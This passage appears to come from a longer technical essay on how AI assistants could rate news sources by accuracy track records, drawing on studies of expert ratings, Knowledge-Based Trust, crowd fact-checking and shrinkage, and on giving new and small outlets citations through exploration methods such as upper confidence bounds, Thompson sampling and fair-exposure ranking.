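NewsGuard's nine criteria for rating news sites include whether a site corrects factual errors, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Lowering an outlet's rating for each correction would favor outlets that never admit mistakes over those that do. The share of known errors that an outlet has corrected is more informative, but someone has to find the errors first.

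Expert ratings combine several kinds of evidence. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. The sets used different criteria, but the correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers estimated the missing ratings and combined the sets into a single score, leaving out NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish them.

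Combining the sets reduces the influence of any one set's biases, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that biases common to all of them would remain. Coverage is also very uneven, with 8,178 of the sites rated by NewsGuard and only 60 by one group of fact-checkers. Another set, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so the researchers gave every unlisted site full marks on it. whatdoesitmean.com therefore scored 1 on the Iffy index, even though it scored 0 with the fact-checkers. A developer who treats missing evidence as good evidence could overrate sources in the same way across an entire table.

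Different anchors can also produce conflicting ratings for a famous outlet. Reuters has the highest possible score, 1.00, in the combined expert ratings, but only five of its 26 merger rumours came true. Merger rumours are a tiny part of what Reuters publishes, so both figures could be right. A developer who used merger rumours as the only anchor would probably rate Reuters too low.

### Comparing facts automatically

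Checking claims by hand is slow, but *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes an automated method developed at Google. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion claims about simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, from web pages. By default, the method starts by assuming that every site is right 80% of the time. From that, it estimates which claims are true, then uses those estimates to update each site's accuracy, and repeats both steps. It also estimates how often the programs misread a page, so that those errors don't count against the site.

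The resulting scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also manually checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging evidence that anchoring ratings to track records can identify good sources that few people know.

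However, the method relies on agreement between sites, and sites copy from one another. Suppose three sites, each assumed to be 80% accurate, state the year a ferry service began, and there are ten possible wrong answers. If two sites agree and the third gives a different year, the method gives the majority's answer a 97% probability. But if one of those two copied the other, there are only two independent answers, and each should have a probability of about 45%. Dong and colleagues recognised this problem but had no way to detect copying across billions of pages.

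Their method also works better for simple facts, such as birthplaces, than for news. It can't check whether a minister misled parliament. Some sites also earned high scores by stating trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site that listed its films as being in Hindi. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), the project that extracted the facts contributed little to Google's main database, partly because too few new facts met the database's standard of 99% precision.

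### Asking crowds about articles

Another option is to ask ordinary people to rate individual articles instead of outlets. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 20 articles each, drawn from a set of 207. Participants read only the headline and opening sentences, though half also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched every article, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

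The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average rating from eight people who saw the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and with 22 people it rose to 0.66. Comparing these figures with 0.62 slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the others as much as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The crowd still did well for people who had done no research.

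Getting ten ratings for an article costs about $0.90, so rating 50 articles from an outlet would cost about $45. Even if the crowd judged every article correctly, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points for an outlet with 80% of its articles accurate. A sample of that size is enough to identify a very careless outlet but not to rank two good ones.

These 50 articles would have to be a random sample of the outlet's work. The articles in the experiment came from Facebook, which had deliberately included more posts that were popular or that its software had flagged as likely to be false. Allen and colleagues also excluded 299 of the original 796 links because the headline and opening sentences contained no factual claim. An average from such a sample wouldn't represent an outlet's ordinary reporting.

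### Whether hiding the name removes familiarity

People distrust unfamiliar outlets, so a developer might want them to rate articles without knowing the publisher. In the experiment, this made ratings slightly less accurate, because the publishers' names were slightly useful overall. Hiding them lowered the crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 83% of the time without the publisher and 86% with it.

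Hiding the publisher's name prevents raters from marking an article down just because the publisher is unfamiliar, but they may still recognise a newspaper's style or remember the story. People in experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues found repeated statements more believable, so raters may still find a claim more believable if an assistant has already repeated it to them.

The experiment measured agreement with fact-checkers, not whether hiding names narrowed the gap between famous and unknown outlets. A developer could test this by having separate groups rate the same articles with and without outlet names, then comparing how much the ratings change for famous and unknown outlets. Raters who had never used the assistant would also be less likely to have seen its claims before.

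### How exposure leaks into an anchor

An anchor for trust ratings is less useful if citations affect it too. Experts may judge well-known sources more leniently. If an assistant repeats a newspaper's claim and other websites copy it, an automated method may count the copies as independent support. A widely read outlet also has more readers to point out its mistakes, which could improve its correction record.

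Prominence can also make an outlet's track record look worse. Fact-checkers have more reason to examine a story that millions of people have seen, so a prominent outlet may collect more "false" verdicts without making more mistakes per article. The share of checked claims that proved false is a fairer measure than the total, but it is still misleading if fact-checkers mostly choose suspicious stories.

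Suppose leakage in the two-outlet example raises A's track record by λ for each unit of its score and leaves B's unchanged. A's total feedback is then wλ + (1 − w)β. With half the weight on the track record, A overtakes B again if λ is above 0.2. Even if the developer used only the track record, A would come first if λ was above one third.

Checking the same number of randomly chosen claims from every outlet, however often the assistant cites it, would prevent some of these leaks. But checkable claims are a biased sample of reporting. About 16% of the companies in the merger rumours owned one of the world's most valuable brands, compared with less than 1% of companies in actual mergers. Rumours about large, well-known companies were also less likely to come true. An outlet that covers such companies could therefore have a worse track record than an equally careful trade magazine that doesn't.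 Comparing outlets on similar claims would help, but much investigative reporting can't be checked against a later event.

### Short track records

New outlets have few or no checked claims. Automation doesn't solve this, because only 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the Google study had at least five facts that the researchers believed they had extracted correctly.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards a typical value, called the prior. Ma, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design*, studied a version for online marketplaces. Applied to news, it is

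estimated accuracy = (k × m + number of claims that proved right) / (k + number of claims checked),

where m is the prior accuracy and k is its strength. The formula treats every outlet as if it had already made k claims with accuracy m. For the merger rumours, m could be the overall accuracy of 33%. The last column uses a k of 20, chosen for illustration:

| Outlet | Rumours | Came true | After shrinkage |
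|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 158 | 39% | 38% |
| Reuters | 26 | 19% | 25% |
| Bloomberg | 10 | 80% | 49% |
| *Financial Times* | 8 | 63% | 42% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 6 | 17% | 29% |

The *Journal's* estimate hardly changes because 158 rumours outweigh the prior. Bloomberg still comes first, but its estimate is much less extreme. The *Los Angeles Times* moves ahead of Reuters because one success in six attempts is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than five in 26.

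A stronger prior reduces the effect of early luck, but it makes good newcomers look worse than they are and poor ones look better. Ma and colleagues used data from a video app to simulate a market in which users were more likely to choose videos with good past ratings. With a fairly weak prior, the best videos that all of the first four viewers liked were later chosen over six times as often as the best videos that only one liked. A very strong prior removed this difference, but the system could then hardly distinguish good videos from bad ones, so users' total loss from not getting the best available video was almost three times as high as with no prior.

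The prior can favour incumbents. Suppose an incumbent's long track record shows 80% accuracy, and a newcomer is right 90% of the time. With a prior accuracy of 70% and a k of 20, the newcomer needs more than 20 checked claims to overtake the incumbent. If the developer uses a prior of 50% because many new sites are poor, the newcomer needs more than 60. The disadvantage is even greater if fact-checkers rarely look at outlets that the assistant doesn't cite.

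Basing a new source's prior on traffic, age or existing trust ratings would let fame influence the anchor again. It would be safer to check a random sample of earlier newcomers of the same kind and base the prior on their track records. This would still underrate an unusually good newcomer at first, and the developer would discover that only by continuing to check its claims.

### Values and relevance

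People trust outlets for reasons other than accuracy. A reader may trust a local weekly because it covers her island, or a religious newspaper because it takes her beliefs seriously. A financial newspaper could have a better track record than either and still be useless for questions about her island or her beliefs. Anchoring a general trust rating to accuracy would wrongly treat these reasons as errors.

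A developer can avoid this by scoring accuracy separately. The track record would anchor only that score. The assistant would judge relevance for each question and let readers choose outlets that suit their values. Some expert raters already make a similar distinction. Three of the six sets of ratings that Lin and colleagues compared cover more than one dimension, such as reliability and bias. The researchers give the *New York Times* as an example, since its articles can lean left and still be accurate.

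The separation won't be perfect. Ratings on the dimensions correlated fairly strongly, perhaps because careful outlets also tend to be less biased, or because raters who like an outlet score it highly on everything. Citations could still influence the choices readers make based on values, though this would do less harm if each reader's choices affected only their own answers. Someone also has to decide which claims are important enough to check. Because an accuracy score doesn't count the stories a newspaper leaves out, two newspapers could both get perfect scores and still give readers very different pictures of the same election.

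## Giving new and small sources a chance to be cited

A track record can show that a new outlet is accurate, but readers can't get to know the outlet from AI answers that never cite it. Exploration gives sources whose accuracy is uncertain a chance to appear. The drawback is that some readers see an untested source instead of the one with the best ratings so far.

Suppose an established source satisfies 60% of readers, and the newcomers that could replace it satisfy 50% on average. An assistant that gives newcomers a tenth of its citations satisfies 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% of readers. If it finds a newcomer that satisfies 70% and cites that one in place of the established source, the figure rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%, even while it keeps trying other newcomers. The one-point loss is immediate and certain, but the gain comes later and only if a better newcomer exists.

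### Three ways to explore

The simplest method is to reserve a share of answers for sources with few ratings. In 90% of answers, the software cites the best-rated sources as usual. In the other 10%, it gives one link to a source picked at random from a pool of relevant sources with few ratings. Once a source has enough ratings, it leaves the pool and the software ranks it with the rest. This method is easy to run and explain, but it ignores early ratings. While both are in the pool, a newcomer with ten bad ratings is as likely to be cited as one with ten good ones.

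Upper confidence bounds direct exploration towards sources that could plausibly be the best. The software adds a bonus for uncertainty to each source's average rating and cites the source with the highest total. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe a version that Pinterest uses to recommend images and products:

bonus = c / √(1 + d × times shown).

Here c sets the size of the bonus and d sets how quickly it shrinks. With c = 0.3 and d = 0.01, a newcomer with an average of 0.45 after 100 showings has a total of 0.66. An incumbent with an average of 0.60 after 10,000 showings has a total of 0.63, so the newcomer is cited. If the newcomer's average is still 0.45 after 1,000 showings, its total falls to 0.54 and the incumbent is cited instead.

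Counting showings works for Pinterest because the company can record whether each one led to a click or a save. Hardly anyone rates a citation, so a bonus based on the number of citations could run out before the developer had learned anything about a new source. The bonus should instead depend on how many ratings the source has received.

Thompson sampling uses random draws to choose which source to cite. For each candidate source with g good ratings out of n, the software draws a number from the distribution Beta(1 + g, 1 + n − g), which covers the plausible values of the source's true approval rate. It then cites the source with the highest number. A source with few ratings has a wide distribution, so its number is sometimes high. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, used the same method in a Google recommender, but with starting values estimated from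 other new items instead of the two 1s.

Suppose an incumbent has 600 good ratings out of 1,000 and competes with one newcomer for a single link:

| Newcomer's ratings so far | Chance that the newcomer gets the link |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 0 good out of 3 | 2.6% |
| 1 good out of 4 | 9% |
| 7 good out of 10 | 70% |
| 70 good out of 100 | 97% |

With Thompson sampling, the newcomer still appears in about one answer in 39 after three bad ratings at the start, and one good rating more than triples that rate. If it is better than the incumbent, it will eventually get most of the citations.

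These methods deal with selective observation, but exposure can still inflate the ratings they collect.

### Randomised search results

In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) were concerned that ranking search results by popularity kept good new pages at the bottom, where nobody found them. They proposed putting all the pages that nobody had visited into a separate pool in random order. The search engine then fills the results from the top, each time taking the next page from the pool with probability r and otherwise the next most popular page. It can also reserve the first few places for the most popular pages.

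A simulation of a community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 users measured the average quality of the pages people visited over a long period. Adding 10% randomness to the search ranking (r = 0.1), starting at the first or second place, gave most of the possible benefit. Randomness was unnecessary when the average page already had 1,000 visits a day, because users then found the good pages anyway. For news, randomness should therefore matter most on subjects with many sources and few readers.

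Pandey and colleagues also tested the idea on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers. One group saw the items in order of popularity. For the other group, the site inserted items that nobody had viewed yet, starting at position 21. In the last 15 days of the 45-day experiment, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group.

The experiment supports promoting unseen items, but it didn't test the recommended 10% near the top of the list. The site left the first 20 places unchanged, and the researchers' measurements of how visits vary with rank imply that the places below them received only about 15% of visits. An answer with five links has no similar low-risk places. If each link after the first had a 10% chance of going to an untested source, about a third of answers would include one. Pandey and colleagues expected few users to notice one new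 page among ten results, but a reader is more likely to notice a source that supports one of an answer's few sentences.

### Live experiments on new content

Researchers have since tested exploration on real users of large recommender systems. On a platform with billions of users, Wang and colleagues reserved one recommendation slot for new or little-seen items and filled the others as before. Over a month, positive interactions with new content rose by 2.5%, and time spent on the platform fell by 0.12%. Time spent on content from small providers rose by 5.5%.

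Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, followed a similar experiment on a Google short-video platform for three months. Reserved places led to about 50% more videos later becoming successful without further help, whether success meant 10,000, one million or ten million positive interactions. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with a small following.

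An ordinary experiment would miss much of this benefit. If only half of the users receive exploration, the videos they discover soon appear in the other half's recommendations too. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own videos. In a separate four-week experiment, they randomly removed part of the collection for some users. Fewer of those users were satisfied and active each day, and the decline grew over time.

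Dividing the sources would be harder for an AI assistant. If only one group of users could see Reuters, the other group might get worse answers for reasons unrelated to exploration. Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected this design at Pinterest partly because limiting the content hurts users. Instead, they compared users who could see new content with users who could see only older content, after removing an equal amount of content at random from the first group.

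Since 2024, changes to Pinterest's recommendation system have contributed to a 350% increase in how often it shows new content. The number of successful content providers rose by 99% in a year. Exploration bonuses were a fairly small part of this. On one part of the site, engagement with little-seen content rose by 17% when Pinterest drew from a separate collection of it, and by 19% when the ranking models received better information about new items. The simple uncertainty bonus added 3%, and a more elaborate version added another 5%. A developer may therefore gain more by first correcting a ranking system that underrates new sources, which also reduces the need for random exploration.

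Similar changes to AI answers would probably have effects in the same direction as these results, but of a different size. One link is a fifth of the citations in an answer with five links, while one video is a small part of a long feed. An unreliable source can also leave a reader with a false belief, which is worse than the few seconds lost to a dull video. Viewers show whether they like a video by watching it, but readers often can't tell whether a source is accurate.

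### Exposure in proportion to merit

Exploration can stop once the developer knows how good a source is. But if two outlets are almost equally good, an assistant that always cites the better one leaves the other with no citations. Fairness of exposure addresses this problem. It concerns how a system should divide attention among sources of known quality.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed setting limits on how a system allocates exposure and then finding the ranking that serves users best within those limits. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, require attention to be proportional to relevance. For any two sources, i and j, the condition is

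exposure of i / merit of i = exposure of j / merit of j.

An answer with a single link can't give sources exposure in proportion to their merit, so Biega and colleagues also define a version of proportional exposure that applies to the total over many rankings. Suppose two newspapers have merits of 0.8 and 0.6 for one kind of question, and each answer can cite only one of them. Over 700 answers, proportional exposure gives them 400 and 300 citations, while an assistant that always picks the better newspaper gives them 700 and 0.

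Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, argue that giving comparable documents comparable exposure prevents runaway popularity loops. This helps only if the developer measures merit by something that citations hardly affect, such as whether a source's claims hold up when checked. If merit is the number of good ratings a source has collected, giving exposure in proportion to merit creates a Pólya urn, in which an early lead can last forever.

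Strict proportionality can also serve readers badly. If one source has a merit of 0.9 and nine others have 0.1 each, the nine weak sources together get half the citations. A developer could avoid this by dividing citations only among sources that meet a minimum standard.

Equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal benefit. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that rankings can meet a fairness condition on exposure and still distribute their impact unfairly among items. For example, an AI model might cite two newspapers equally often, one in the text of answers about subjects people want to read more about and the other in side panels that nobody opens.

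### Does fair ranking make answers worse?

*Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) tests fair ranking in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieves documents and a language model uses them to write its answer. In one example, four companies' pages are equally relevant to a question about running shoes. If the software always passes the same two pages to the model, its answers will probably never mention the other two companies.

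Their fairer system filled each place in the ranking by a random draw. A document's chance of being drawn was proportional to

e^(score^α),

where the retrieval scores were scaled to lie between 1 and 2. At α = 1, the document with the top score was about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the one with the lowest. At α = 8, the ranking was usually almost fixed. The researchers combined three retrieval methods with four language models from Google's Flan family, passed five documents to the model each time, and repeated this for 100 random rankings per question.

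On a task that used news articles, all twelve systems did at least as well with slightly randomised rankings as with fixed ones, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. All twelve did worse when the rankings were almost completely random, and the system with the best fixed-ranking score lost about a third of it.

Random retrieval would probably do more damage on the open web than in this benchmark. About 31% of the documents in the news task were useful to the model, so a random choice often included a useful one. The benchmark also tests personalisation, with documents from each user's own history, and the models are much older and smaller than those in current assistants.

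Fairer retrieval usually led the models to use the documents more evenly, but not always. As retrieval became more random, the models used a smaller share of the documents they received. When few documents were useful, the models could concentrate on those and make exposure less equal than it was at retrieval. The researchers counted a document as used if another model judged that it supported the answer, which isn't the same as the answer showing readers a link to it.

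Even giving every source an equal chance of being retrieved may not be enough to get new and small sources cited, because models share preferences for certain content. When Alemohammad and colleagues asked models only for a list of citations, between 6 and 53 of the 120 papers went uncited, depending on the model, although every paper had the same chance of appearing. They conclude that developers would have to change the models' preferences.

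Suppose an assistant retrieves a newcomer's pages and an incumbent's pages 1,000 times each, but cites the newcomer 2% of the time and the incumbent 40% of the time. The newcomer gets 20 citations and the incumbent gets 400. Doubling the newcomer's retrieval would add only another 20 citations, so it would do little to correct the gap if the newcomer's lower citation rate is a mistake.

### Where exploration can act

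The best stage at which to explore depends on where the system loses new sources. Gudmundsson and colleagues compare how much new content enters each stage with how likely it is to get through it. On Pinterest's page of related images, enough new content reached the final ranking, but most of it ranked too low to be shown. In Pinterest's search, the problem was retrieval. When the researchers retrieved far more new content for a sample of searches, they found plenty that was relevant.

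Monaco and colleagues found that models put popular brand names into their search queries. A developer could start by having the assistant add a search that names no outlet or one that includes a town's name. This would give local sources a chance to appear but wouldn't guarantee it.

During retrieval, the developer could follow Pinterest and keep a separate index of little-known sources. If the assistant retrieves 50 pages, for instance, five might always come from this index. Some systems already vary what they retrieve, as Goyal and colleagues found when they repeated the same questions to Reddit Answers. But this accidental variation doesn't favour sources the developer is uncertain about, and the developer usually doesn't know how likely each source was to appear, which makes the resulting ratings harder to interpret.

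When several pages support the same claim equally well, ordinary software could choose one at random and pass only that page to the language model. The model's preference for better-known sources then can't affect which page is cited, as long as the software's test of whether a page supports the claim doesn't have the same bias.

The least risky way to try out a newer outlet is for the assistant to write its answer from established sources and add a link to the outlet's report below the answer. A poor choice of outlet wouldn't affect the answer, but few readers would see the link, so the developer would learn about the outlet slowly.

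### Costs and safeguards

Readers who receive an exploratory citation may get a worse answer, and they didn't choose to help the developer learn. The developer can limit the harm by exploring only when an established source confirms the claim. The assistant could then cite both sources, or only the newcomer, without changing the answer. However, this mostly tests whether a newcomer repeats what others have already reported, so the developer wouldn't learn the value of a small outlet that breaks its own stories.

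Fabricated outlets are a more serious problem, because exploration favors new sources. If someone creates 1,000 fake news sites and there are 100 genuine new ones, the fake sites receive 91% of any share allotted at random among new sources. Wang and colleagues found that providers uploaded more content when new items had a reserved place, and the same incentive would attract people who make fake sites.

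Minimum checks can remove most fake sites before exploration begins. A developer could require a named owner and a way to contact the editors, check a sample of the outlet's claims, and give one share of exploration to each owner instead of each site. Requirements such as five years of publication or a million readers would be easier to enforce, but they would exclude the newcomers that exploration is supposed to help. Pinterest removes low-quality content before it explores, and its search feature gives no bonus to new items that fall below a minimum level of relevance. A relevance requirement alone wouldn't stop a fake site, which can easily publish a page that fits the question.

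For questions about medicine, voting or emergencies, even a small chance of citing a bad source may be too high. The developer could turn off exploration for these questions and have experts assess new outlets instead. Ratings from low-risk questions can only partly replace expert assessment, since an outlet that covers football well may cover vaccines poorly.

A label such as "new to this assistant" would tell readers that a source is less tested. It could also lower the source's ratings, because people tend to distrust outlets they don't know. The developer could measure this effect by showing the label to a random half of the readers who see the citation.

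### How many showings a newcomer needs

A developer learns very little from citing new and small sources if few readers rate the citations. With 400 yes-or-no ratings, the margin of error for a source's approval rate is about five percentage points. If readers rate one in 1,000 of the citations they are shown, a source must be shown about 400,000 times to get 400 ratings.

Most new outlets would never get 400 ratings. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year about a region's news, reserves one link for new outlets in a tenth of those answers, and divides these links equally among 20 outlets. Each outlet would be shown 5,000 times a year and get about five ratings, so it would take 80 years to reach 400. A small island's weekly newspaper would take even longer.

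The developer could ask for ratings more often. If one showing in 20 produced a rating, 400 ratings would require 8,000 showings, or less than two years in this example. The developer should ask a random sample of the readers who saw the citation, because those who volunteer a rating may be unusually pleased or angry. Thompson sampling would also save showings by showing newcomers with poor early ratings less often. About 20 ratings are usually enough to tell a source that satisfies 30% of readers from one that satisfies 60%.

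For very small outlets, checking their work directly would be more practical. Having ordinary people rate an outlet's articles, as in the experiment by Allen and colleagues, is cheap and requires no citations. The developer could use those ratings to decide which newcomers deserve a share of the exploratory links, and use the links to learn whether readers find those outlets useful.
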